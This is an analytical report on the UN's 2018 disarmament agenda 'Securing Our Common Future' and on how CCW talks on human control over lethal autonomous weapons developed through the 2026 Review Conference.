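# The UN's 2018 disarmament agenda, "Securing Our Common Future", and the control of autonomous weapons

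## What the 2018 agenda is and what a Secretary-General can do with it

"Securing Our Common Future: An Agenda for Disarmament" is a policy document that UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched in a speech at the University of Geneva on 24 May 2018. It covers every kind of weapon, "from hand grenades to hydrogen bombs", as Guterres put it in the speech, and only a few of its 73 pages deal with autonomous weapons. Those pages matter because Guterres took a position in them on whether people must keep control over the use of force, a question governments had formally taken up only the year before. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the University of Geneva*, he said people must keep that control at all times and offered to help states write new rules to ensure it, including legally binding ones.

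*Securing Our Common Future* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2018) uses a working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one that can select and attack a target without human intervention. States have never agreed on an exact definition. They judge such weapons against international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions to spare civilians. These duties apply whatever weapon a state uses. The dispute is over whether they are enough for a weapon that selects its own targets, or whether a new rule is also needed.

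### Legal standing

The agenda is labelled a "non-paper", a diplomatic term for a text circulated for discussion without official status. No UN body adopted it and no state signed it. Guterres wrote in the foreword that he did not mean to impose specific measures on member states or take over their responsibilities.

The agenda sets out its commitments in boxes headed "Action" throughout the text, and the subject of almost every sentence in them is the Secretary-General or a UN body. The Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), part of the UN Secretariat, and the autonomous UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) appear repeatedly. For example, UNODA "will organize", UNIDIR "will convene", and the Secretary-General "will support". Recommendations to governments appear in the running text, usually with the verb "should".

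Seven years after the agenda's launch, UNODA still consulted it but took its instructions from states. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) lists all the mandates of the disarmament programme, which are resolutions and decisions of the General Assembly and the Security Council. The agenda is not on the list. Elsewhere, the budget states that UNODA will be "informed by" the agenda so far as the Office's mandates allow.

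The 2018 agenda is about as strong as anything a Secretary-General could have produced. *Chapter XV* of the United Nations Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer", who reports to the General Assembly every year and carries out the functions that the main UN organs assign. Article 99 adds one political power, the right to bring to the Security Council any matter that may threaten international peace. The role has also grown through practice, and the United Nations' own description of it gives prominence to "good offices", meaning steps taken in public or in private to stop disputes from arising or spreading. A Secretary-General can also convene meetings, publish reports and speak out. Nothing in the Charter allows a Secretary-General to negotiate on behalf of states or to bind them to a rule.

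Guterres kept within these limits in Geneva. He said he would support member states on autonomous weapons, lend his good offices in disputes over cyberattacks, and bring together scientists and engineers committed to peaceful uses of technology. He could promise more in a few areas where he already had money or authority. He pledged resources from the UN Peacebuilding Fund for work on illicit small arms, and he based a planned mechanism for investigating biological weapons on his existing powers. He named no comparable fund or authority for autonomous weapons, so the outcome there depended on what states did with his offer.

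A Secretary-General also faces a political limit, because any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a candidate for the post. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*, the United States used this power to deny Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term. Guterres leaves office in December 2026, and his successor does not have to keep the agenda, since it is Guterres's own initiative.

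### Structure and implementation plan

The text has five parts. The first is a diagnosis: a world on the brink of a new cold war, record military spending, and disarmament institutions that have stagnated since the turn of the century. Three parts then set out the priorities that Guterres named in his speech:

- "Disarmament to save humanity" deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and with new strategic weapons, including in outer space.
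- "Disarmament that saves lives" deals with conventional arms, from explosive weapons in cities to small arms and badly kept ammunition depots.
- "Disarmament for future generations" deals with new technologies, among them autonomous weapons and cyberattacks.

The fifth part, on partnerships, covers the people and institutions that would have to do the work: the UN's disarmament bodies, regional organisations, women, young people, civil society and industry. Some UN material lists this part as a fourth pillar.

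Earlier Secretaries-General had also championed disarmament. Bauer's *The UN Secretary-General's launch of a new disarmament agenda*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identifies three new features of the 2018 agenda: its humanitarian perspective, its comprehensive scope and its link to new technologies. Bauer adds that the agenda's third priority, which covers new technologies, is closely tied to its second, which covers conventional arms, because new technologies can change how conventional arms work and how lethal they are. This explains why governments discuss autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons, even though the agenda puts them in a separate part from conventional arms.

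In his closing chapter Guterres promised an implementation plan and said that the UN would monitor progress. The plan appeared in early October 2018. It arranges the promises into about 40 numbered actions, each divided into smaller steps and each with a status label. Sanders-Zakre, in *UN Tracks Progress on Disarmament Agenda*, gave the first tally:

| Status in October 2018 | Steps |
|---|---|
| Completed | 5 |
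| In progress | 41 |
| Ongoing | 16 |
| In development | 28 |
| Not started | 21 |
| Total | 111 |

A step could be labelled complete once UN officials had done their part, whatever governments did next. For example, one of the five completed steps was UN support for a group doing preparatory work on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. The group released its final report in June 2018, but states had not begun to negotiate the treaty.

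States and regional organisations could also sign up as a "champion" or "supporter" of particular actions in the plan, and UNODA added these names to it in a February 2019 update. According to the plan's web page, the United Nations' *Securing our common future, An Agenda for Disarmament*, both groups agreed to take an active leadership role through political commitments, money or direct involvement. The arrangement was voluntary and created no obligation towards other states.

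Bauer saw the status labels as a tool for monitoring progress, and they worked as one while UN staff kept them current. The page was last updated on 5 November 2021, so a reader at the end of 2026 sees labels that are five years old.

### Two forums, two ways of deciding

States have to make any new rule on autonomous weapons themselves, and they have two main places to do so at the UN. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The convention itself contains only general provisions, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, and the bans and restrictions are in protocols annexed to it. The five protocols cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States can add protocols, so a sixth could cover lethal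 autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

The convention had 128 High Contracting Parties, the states that have joined it, in March 2025, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. States join each protocol separately, so even a protocol that every state in the negotiations accepted does not automatically bind them all. At that date, the first protocol had 121 parties and the fifth had 99.

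The CCW works by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. At the review conference of November 2026, for instance, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* recorded broad backing for a binding instrument, but Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reported that the conference did not launch negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

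The other place is the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote and none can block a resolution alone. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, votes on draft resolutions and sends them to the full Assembly for a second vote. But resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations, so governments may ignore them.

A majority in the General Assembly can still start negotiations on a treaty. It did so for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The major military powers can veto a text in a forum that works by consensus, and they can decline to sign one negotiated by majority vote.

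In the agenda, Guterres described the disarmament institutions as "hobbled by archaic rules". He suggested that processes that a majority starts in the General Assembly could be a solution, provided that states keep the means to protect their national security.

States must also choose between a legally binding instrument, such as a treaty or a CCW protocol, and a political declaration. A state that joins a binding instrument violates international law if it breaks the rules. A political declaration is a public promise that governments can usually agree on faster, but breaking it harms only a government's reputation. For autonomous weapons, the agenda allows for either.

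### How states and commentators received it

Bauer found that member states responded largely positively to the agenda, with numerous supportive statements in the First Committee in the autumn of 2018. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, however, only China mentioned the agenda in the committee's general debate, and it welcomed it. The other four, which are among the states with most to lose from new limits on weapons, passed over an easy chance to endorse the document, and Bauer expected obstacles to its implementation as a result. Their silence in one debate is weak evidence of opposition, since they may have had other priorities that week.

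Jayantha Dhanapala, a former head of disarmament at the UN, had predicted this within two weeks of the launch. In *UN Chief's Disarmament Agenda Faces Rough Waters*, Dhanapala argued that the permanent members want a Secretary-General who is more "Secretary" than "General", and that they had ignored the five-point plan of Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon. Dhanapala also asked who would drive the new agenda through UN disarmament machinery that dated from 1978 and had largely rusted. The champions of the implementation plan were a partial answer, but only for the actions that some government chose to adopt.

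Others objected to the content. Sanders-Zakre's *UN Unveils Broad Disarmament Agenda* (*Arms Control Today*, 2018) warned that the agenda's breadth might make it hard to focus on any single issue, and noted that none of the main nuclear proposals was new. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) complained that Guterres had praised the nuclear ban treaty without calling on all states to join it.

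Autonomous weapons drew less comment. *Our world is going backwards*, from the United Nations Association of the United Kingdom (UNA-UK), interpreted the speech as a signal of support for a prohibition. But Guterres had offered only to support binding arrangements that keep humans in control, and these could regulate autonomous weapons without banning them.

The most searching criticism came from Randy Rydell, who worked in UNODA from 1998 to 2014. In *The Guterres Disarmament Agenda*, Rydell (2019) called the nuclear proposals a "recitation of ends" with very little about how to persuade states to pursue them, beyond dialogue and engagement. He also asked where the money and staff would come from, and found no answer in the text. He thought better of several proposals on conventional arms. But his criticism about persuasion also applies to the passage on autonomous weapons, because an offer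 of support doesn't give a government that sees no need for new rules a reason to change its mind. Guterres had named a source of funding for small arms, and some champions later promised money, but neither amounted to a budget for the whole agenda.

How damaging this is depends on what one expects of the agenda. Guterres claimed little for it, saying he hoped it would revive dialogue and negotiations, stimulate ideas and create momentum. Rydell himself gave a historical argument for judging it on those terms. Every Secretary-General since 1946 has taken up disarmament, he wrote, and all understood that real progress depended on member states. Their aim was "less to cause disarmament than to cultivate a political environment" in which it could advance. They raised questions, gathered data, set priorities and rallied already sympathetic governments. Ban Ki-moon, for example, visited Hiroshima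 and Nagasaki and created the post of high representative for disarmament, but the nuclear powers kept their arsenals.

On that view, the lack of a treaty on autonomous weapons does not by itself count against the agenda. But the standard is lenient, since almost any document can be said to stimulate ideas, and governments were already debating autonomous weapons before Guterres spoke. Showing that the agenda had influence would require finding states or UN bodies that took up its wording or its offers of help and did something they probably would not have done without it.

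## What the agenda says about new weapon technologies and human control

Part IV of the agenda, "Disarmament for future generations", devotes about two of its seven pages to autonomous weapons. Early in the document, Guterres grants that greater precision and timely data can protect lives, but he worries about the speed of change. He writes that game-changing weapons used to appear about once a generation, whereas technological change is now accelerating and there is a general sense that the rules cannot keep up.

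In the agenda, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Guterres sorts his concerns about new weapon technologies into four kinds. The legal concern is that some weapons may strain existing rules. Autonomous weapons raise the question of who is accountable for an attack, and remotely piloted drones give their users an incentive to reinterpret the law on the use of force. Under non-proliferation, he worries that synthetic biology and genome editing could make prohibited weapons easier to obtain, and that 3D printing could help controlled items spread unnoticed. Under peace and security, he mentions hypersonic weapons, which could unsettle relations between rival states, and cyberattacks, which let a state do harm without crossing the threshold that would justify armed self-defence. His ethical concern is that many of these technologies may be repugnant to the public conscience.

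Autonomous weapons appear by name only under the legal heading, but they also fit under other headings. Guterres warns that autonomy and remote operation could make war seem free of casualties and so make leaders more willing to use force. He also notes moral objections to giving machines "the discretion and power to end human life".

On cyberspace, besides offering his good offices, he promises to encourage states to follow the norms of responsible behaviour that are emerging there.

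### The argument about autonomous weapons

Guterres uses a working definition of autonomous weapons as systems that can select and attack a target without human intervention. He says the technology to deploy them already exists, but reports "very real doubts" that anyone could use them lawfully in any circumstance.

He then distinguishes autonomy from automation. He notes that armed forces have long used weapons that carry out some functions without an operator, such as the V-1 flying bomb of the Second World War and the anti-personnel landmine. The functions he lists are navigation, arming and activation, but not choosing a target. He argues that international law constrains the use of these weapons and that their actions are "reliably predictable", whereas autonomous weapons "may perform unanticipated or unexplainable actions".

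This contrast is weaker than it seems, because predictable machinery does not guarantee lawful effects. A landmine predictably explodes when someone steps on it, but the soldier who lays it cannot know who that will be, which is a major reason most states have banned landmines. A V-1 flew a preset course, but its launch crew could not know where in a large city it would land. Still, a commander cannot judge an attack in advance without knowing roughly what the weapon will do, and machine learning may make that harder to know.

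Guterres accepts that artificial intelligence had already surpassed people at narrow tasks such as board games and pattern recognition, and that new technology may make some weapons more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. But he holds that machines were still far from being able to reliably make the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precaution require. He adds that others, whom he does not name, argue that no weapon could ever make these judgements, because international humanitarian law presupposes human judgement and accountability.

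The claim about what machines could do in 2018 is empirical, and better technology could overturn it. Semafor's *UN secretary general seeks ban on AI weapons* mentions a roboticist who already disputes it, arguing that autonomous weapons can tell civilians from combatants better than frightened soldiers can. Tests could partly settle the question of distinction, for example by measuring how often a system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Proportionality is harder to test, because two competent commanders can disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Guterres's wording also leaves unclear what standard a machine would have to meet. He asks for "sufficiently human-like decisions", but a machine might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do without making decisions the way humans do.

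No test result could refute the claim of principle, because it concerns whom the law addresses. The law places its duties on people, and a court cannot put a machine on trial. But a defender of autonomous weapons can accept all of this, because a commander who launches a weapon after judging what it is likely to hit and what harm that will do has exercised human judgement and remains accountable for the result. The principle requires a person to make the judgement, but does not specify how long before the strike or in how much detail.

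Guterres's two main requests rest on different parts of this argument. He writes that, in the meantime, it "seems prudent" for states to exercise restraint in developing and acquiring weapons whose lawful use is in doubt. This request follows from the empirical claim, so the reason for restraint would disappear if the doubts were resolved. His demand that humans remain in control "at all times" would still apply, so it must rest on either the claim of principle or the moral objection to machines that decide to kill. Guterres never chooses between these grounds, so a government could support his position on any of them.

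### Two gaps in the wording

The commitment on human control was worded in several ways. In the printed agenda, Guterres promises to support states in developing new measures, including through "political or legally binding arrangements". In the launch speech, according to the transcript that UNA-UK published, he said "including legally binding arrangements" and did not mention political ones. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* (2018) quotes only the binding half of the printed phrase and so omits the political option, though it introduces the quotation with "such as", which leaves room for other measures. Later in 2018, in the UN's *Secretary-General Welcomes Consensus on Possible Guiding Principles*, his spokesman restated the commitment as support for "new measures", without specifying their form.

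These versions do not contradict one another, because "including" does not rule out other measures. But they differ in emphasis, which mattered in 2018, when the campaign was pressing states to begin negotiating a treaty or protocol that November. A government that wanted only a political declaration could cite the printed agenda as easily as the campaign could. Guterres soon took a firmer position and began calling for a ban under international law in November 2018, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018) records.

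Guterres also asks states for more than he says they agree on. All sides, he writes, appear to agree that "at a minimum, human oversight over the use of force is necessary", but in the action box a few lines later he asks for control at all times. He defines neither word. In ordinary usage, a person can oversee a weapon by watching what it does and stepping in if something goes wrong, whereas control suggests that a person decides what it does, which is a stronger standard. As the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots points out, a UNESCO ethics commission had already recommended in September 2017 that people retain control over weapon systems and the use of force.

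"At all times" is ambiguous as well. It could mean that a person must decide on every use of force, which a commander could do at the moment of launch. Or it could mean that a person must stay in control of an attack until impact. Taken literally, the second reading would rule out ordinary artillery shells, which nobody can call back, so Guterres can hardly have meant it. But the first would permit a weapon that searches for targets for days after a single order. States would have to agree on a standard somewhere between the two, and the agenda contains little guidance on where.

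### An example: a drone that waits for a radar

Loitering munitions show why human control matters. The UN's *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025) describes them as one-way attack aircraft that combine features of drones and missiles, in which the aircraft is itself the weapon and can circle until it strikes. Suppose a crew loads such a drone with the signal patterns of several enemy air-defence radars and sends it to an area behind the front. The drone circles, listens for signals, and dives into the first source that matches, without anyone approving the strike.

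The drone clearly attacks without human intervention. The definition also requires that it *select* its target, and the agenda's wording leaves open whether the target is a class of objects or an individual object. The crew chose the class, radars that emit certain signals, and the drone chose the particular radar. If choosing the class is enough, people selected the target and the drone is an automated weapon, somewhat like a landmine with a better sensor. If selection means picking out the individual object, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

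Guterres's test of predictability does not settle the matter either. The drone follows a simple matching rule and need not use machine learning, so its behaviour is as predictable as that of many older weapons. But the crew cannot predict the drone's surroundings. A civilian radar might emit a similar signal, or the enemy might park a mobile radar beside a hospital an hour after the launch. In the second case, the drone would identify its target correctly, but the attack could still be disproportionate.

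Whether the crew meets the standard of control can depend on how large an area the drone searches and for how long. If it searches a few square kilometres of open sea for ten minutes, the crew can form a fair idea of everything it might hit, and there is a good case that they control the use of force. If the same drone, running the same software, searches a populated province for eight hours, they are relying on a guess about where radars and civilians will be by evening. The agenda sets no limit on area or time, although Guterres does urge states to agree on limitations for autonomy in weapons.

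A radio link would let an operator watch the drone and abort its attack, which would meet the standard of oversight that Guterres thought everyone accepted. But an enemy can jam that link. The UN notes in the same 2025 report that battlefield interference is leading militaries to build more artificial intelligence into uncrewed systems, so that they depend less on vulnerable communications, including the link a person would need to oversee an attack.

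The agenda does settle some points. The law of armed conflict applies to the drone, whatever anyone calls it. The state that acquires it must first check that it can use it lawfully, and should hold back if it has doubts. A person must control the force used. The agenda leaves governments to negotiate who selects the target, how long the drone may search and over what area.

### What the UN did about the technology actions

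Part IV contains five promises about technology that UN bodies could carry out largely on their own. These do not include its commitments on cyberspace or the one on human control, which depended on the Geneva talks.

Guterres promised to raise awareness of new weapon technologies, including through a report to the General Assembly in 2018. The UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2017) had already requested that report. The Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote in December 2017, more than five months before the agenda's launch. India had first brought the subject to the First Committee in 1988, according to UNODA, and a Secretary-General's report followed in 1990. After 2006 the Assembly passed no resolution on the subject until the 2017 one.

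That report, A/73/177, covers artificial intelligence and autonomous systems alongside biology and chemistry, missiles, space, electromagnetic weapons and new materials. The First Committee welcomed the report in the UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2018), took note of the agenda's reference to it and asked for an update. The Secretary-General has produced a new edition every year since, up to A/80/237 in July 2025.

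UNODA (2020) describes its enhanced version of that year's report as part of its efforts to implement the agenda's Action 24, on raising awareness of the implications of new weapon technologies. The introduction to the Secretary-General's 2025 report does not mention the agenda, and instead cites as its authority an Assembly resolution and the Pact for the Future, which heads of state and government agreed in 2024. The UN's *Action 27(e)*, a page that tracks the Pact's promises, gives 31 August 2026 as the deadline for the next edition and lists it as "not started". There is no sign of a published 2026 report.

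The reports keep governments informed but add little to the debate about autonomous weapons. The 2025 edition's section on artificial intelligence describes swarms, autonomous navigation and decision-support systems, warns of biased data and unreliable sensors, and recommends governance at every stage from design to decommissioning. It does not return to whether a machine could apply distinction or proportionality.

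In 2018 the Secretary-General's report called for vigilance about technologies that could imperil future generations, in almost the same words as the agenda, and the First Committee's resolution contained a similar call. Article 36, a disarmament organisation, complained in *Envisioning sustainable security* (July 2019) that beyond such calls it was unclear how anyone should assess new developments or avert the threats. It also objected that UN texts tend to portray innovation as a force that nobody can govern, which discourages governments from trying. The second complaint is only partly fair to the agenda. Guterres does dwell on the pace of change, but he also asks states to hold back from acquiring doubtful weapons, which assumes that they can.

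UNIDIR was responsible for two of the five promises, which were to publish accessible studies on new weapon technologies and to bring governments, researchers, civil society and companies together to discuss them. It has done both. Three of the four footnotes in the artificial intelligence section of the 2025 report cite UNIDIR studies, on military uses of AI, priorities for governing them and national strategies. Its Innovations Dialogue, a conference on new technologies, covered quantum technologies in 2024, and UNIDIR scheduled the 2026 edition, on electromagnetic disruption, for 11 November. In its report on 2021, UNIDIR called itself "a key implementing partner" of the agenda. It is unclear how much of this work the agenda caused. UNIDIR exists to study disarmament, and its trustees considered a research programme that included dialogue on new technologies in June 2018, only weeks after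 the agenda's launch, so its staff had probably planned much of the work already.

Guterres also promised to work with scientists, engineers and industry on responsible innovation. His model was the physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, and he welcomed the roboticists and companies that had spoken out against turning artificial intelligence into a weapon. The clearest result is an EU-funded project that UNODA runs with SIPRI. Its main product, UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, came out on 31 July 2025. The handbook is meant to help civilian AI developers recognise and reduce the risk that "irresponsible actors" will divert or misuse their work.

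UNODA then took the handbook's message to developers. Its *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025) describes a session at a robotics conference in Seoul that September, hosted by Google DeepMind and Seoul National University, and a visit to researchers at Princeton in October. UNODA says it did this because technical experts in civilian AI often do not know about the risks to international security or are unsure what they could do about them. That is a sensible reason, but the project addresses the misuse of civilian technology. The handbook's stated aim does not cover a defence ministry that orders an autonomous weapon from a contractor, since nothing is being diverted from civilian use.

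The remaining promise was about weapon reviews, a state's checks on whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to carry out these reviews, and Guterres describes them as a responsibility that all states share. Each state reviews its own weapons, and he thought that greater openness about the results would build confidence and help states reach common views on how the law applies. UNODA was to work with UNIDIR to organise an informal process for states to exchange information and experience. There is no published account of such a process, its participants or its findings. Because the process was meant to be informal, officials may have met privately, but confidential meetings would have done little for the openness that Guterres wanted.

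This gap matters more for autonomous weapons than the other gaps do. A review is the only safeguard in the agenda that applies to a particular weapon before anyone uses it. Guterres called sharing experience "especially vital" where the law is in doubt. Officials reviewing the radar-hunting drone would have to decide whether it is lawful in general or only within certain limits of time and area. If states compared their answers, they would work out what human control requires in practice without first having to agree on a definition.

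## How the Geneva talks handled human control, 2018 to 2026

The agenda left governments to decide what human control requires in practice. CCW parties had taken up that subject before Guterres became Secretary-General. In 2013 they called for informal expert meetings on LAWS, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At their review conference in December 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, which first met in November 2017.

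Making a rule in the CCW takes three decisions. First, the parties give the GGE a mandate that sets its topic, duration and intended result. They do this at an annual meeting or at the review conference they hold about every five years. The GGE then drafts a text and adopts it in a report. Finally, the parties decide whether to turn the text into a protocol. All three decisions need consensus, so a government that dislikes the direction of the talks can stop them at any stage, or agree only if the wording is weakened.

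In the spring of 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 26 states in favour of banning autonomous weapons, including China, which wanted to ban only their use and not their development. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed negotiating any new law.

### From responsibility to control

In August 2018 the GGE agreed on a list of possible guiding principles. The one closest to Guterres's demand was that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". This was less than he had asked for three months earlier, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can stop. Another principle required states to operate the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". In military usage this means the line of authority along which orders pass, so the principle establishes who is responsible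 for a weapon but not how closely that person must direct it.

The GGE added a principle on human-machine interaction in 2019. Such interaction should ensure that a weapon is used lawfully, but it "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages" of the weapon's life. All the parties, including the five that had opposed new law, thus accepted that people must play some part in keeping the use of these weapons lawful. But a state could argue that careful design and testing were enough, because the principle sets no minimum level of human involvement in the attack itself.

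The mandates of 2021 and 2023 dealt with what the talks should produce. In December 2021 the parties told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In November 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by the end of 2026 (United Nations, 2025). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a speech (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The 2023 wording allowed supporters of a treaty to draft text structured like one, while opponents could say that they had agreed to nothing binding.

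In den Bosch collected the elements in a rolling text and revised it as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came closer to the agenda than the guiding principles had. Its central sentence begins "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" and gives compliance with international law as the purpose. The phrase combines two terms. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while treaty supporters usually ask for control. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the combined phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament programme that reports on the talks.

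The December text gives the phrase some content through a list of measures. States should:

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person's intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself;
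- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These measures help in assessing the radar-hunting drone discussed earlier. The drone falls within the December definition, which does not exclude a weapon merely because a person "sets the parameters of the target(s)". The size of the search area and the duration of the search also become part of the test of control. But the list contains no figures, so two governments could apply it to the same drone and reach different conclusions.

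The text was also weaker than its central sentence suggests, because most of the measures use the verb "should" and would remain recommendations even in a binding protocol. The firmest rule related to control prohibited using LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The whole text was provisional, since the GGE worked on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

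### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

Support for moving on to negotiations grew while the GGE was still drafting. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken that position, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Of these, 66 were CCW parties, about half of the convention's membership, but even a large majority would not have been enough to start negotiations.

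Several participants worried about what would be lost in seeking consensus. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at an online consultation in January 2026 noted the rolling text's lack of language on predictability, reliability and traceability. At the March session, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs simply to reach agreement, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In den Bosch opened the last session by reminding delegates that their task was to formulate elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a machine-made transcript (United Nations, 2026).

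The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The fullest account of its contents is a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The report kept much of the December list. Under the report, states should operate LAWS under responsible human command and control, with suitable limits on the types of targets and on the scale, duration and area of an operation. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily. Responsibility for the use of a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

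Other parts became weaker or disappeared. The text now calls for the ability to stop or disable a weapon only where feasible. The definition excludes systems where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. The radar-hunting drone still falls within it, because its crew chooses neither the particular radar nor the moment of the strike. The most serious loss was the ban on unpredictable weapons. 日本時事新聞 reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, complained that this ban had wide support but did not reach the final text. In the ICRC's view, the GGE failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and merely confirmed general principles of humanitarian law.

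The article does not mention the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but its absence from a news summary does not prove that the GGE cut it. The wording the article does give, responsible human command and control, goes back to the 2018 guiding principles. This form of human control has been the easiest for all the parties to accept, since armed forces already work through a chain of command.

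Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames the United States and Russia, citing a *Washington Post* article of 26 September. Agreement was limited in other ways too. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye made its consent conditional on a stated understanding of the elements, according to a UN transcript. The international lawyers' blog EJIL: Talk! subtitled its *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) "Consensus Without Agreement?".

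### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties had to decide on a new mandate at the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Three proposals were circulating beforehand. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 4 November the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text.

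Russia delayed the opening day by objecting to the meeting's agenda, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) traces the disruption to a dispute over the rights of observers, who include campaigners. Russia had used a similar tactic two years earlier. It refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless they restricted observers, so the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). In 2026 the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

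Schialer's proposal nevertheless won the backing of a clear majority early in the week. A dozen states even supported the one-year deadline. But by Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of Schialer's text in square brackets, the diplomatic mark for disputed text. Løvold describes how the wording then changed behind closed doors:

1. On Friday afternoon a draft offered negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain.
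2. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.
4. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

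Much of this account rests on what people in the room told Løvold, who favours a treaty, but the result is not in doubt. According to 日本時事新聞, which used the version of the final document that UNODA marked as adopted, the GGE is to produce an instrument by consensus, and the parties have not decided in advance what kind of instrument it will be. It should set out how humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how states can put that law into practice. The GGE must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

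| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The choice of verb matters less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. The CCW parties had also used "elaborate" in their 2021 mandate. Between 2021 and 2026 the object of the verb changed from possible measures to elements of an instrument and then to an instrument, which is slow but real progress. The larger loss in November was the word "protocol", which would have let the GGE spend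 two years on the content of binding rules. Delegates can now go on arguing about whether the rules should bind anyone, and because the GGE decides by consensus, any state can also block a recommendation in favour of a protocol.

### Why the parties disagree

According to a summary in 日本時事新聞, the United States preferred a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, and that nobody had shown that LAWS need new legal limits. The point about revision has some merit, because the details of a treaty on software could quickly become outdated. But states could also easily abandon a non-binding text, and a protocol could contain a few lasting prohibitions and leave the technical detail to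 guidelines.

In its papers for the talks, Russia has accepted that people should control lethal autonomous weapons but insisted that each state choose the form of control for itself. It has also argued that these weapons could be more accurate than human operators and so cause fewer accidental deaths. There was a more immediate obstacle in November, because the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

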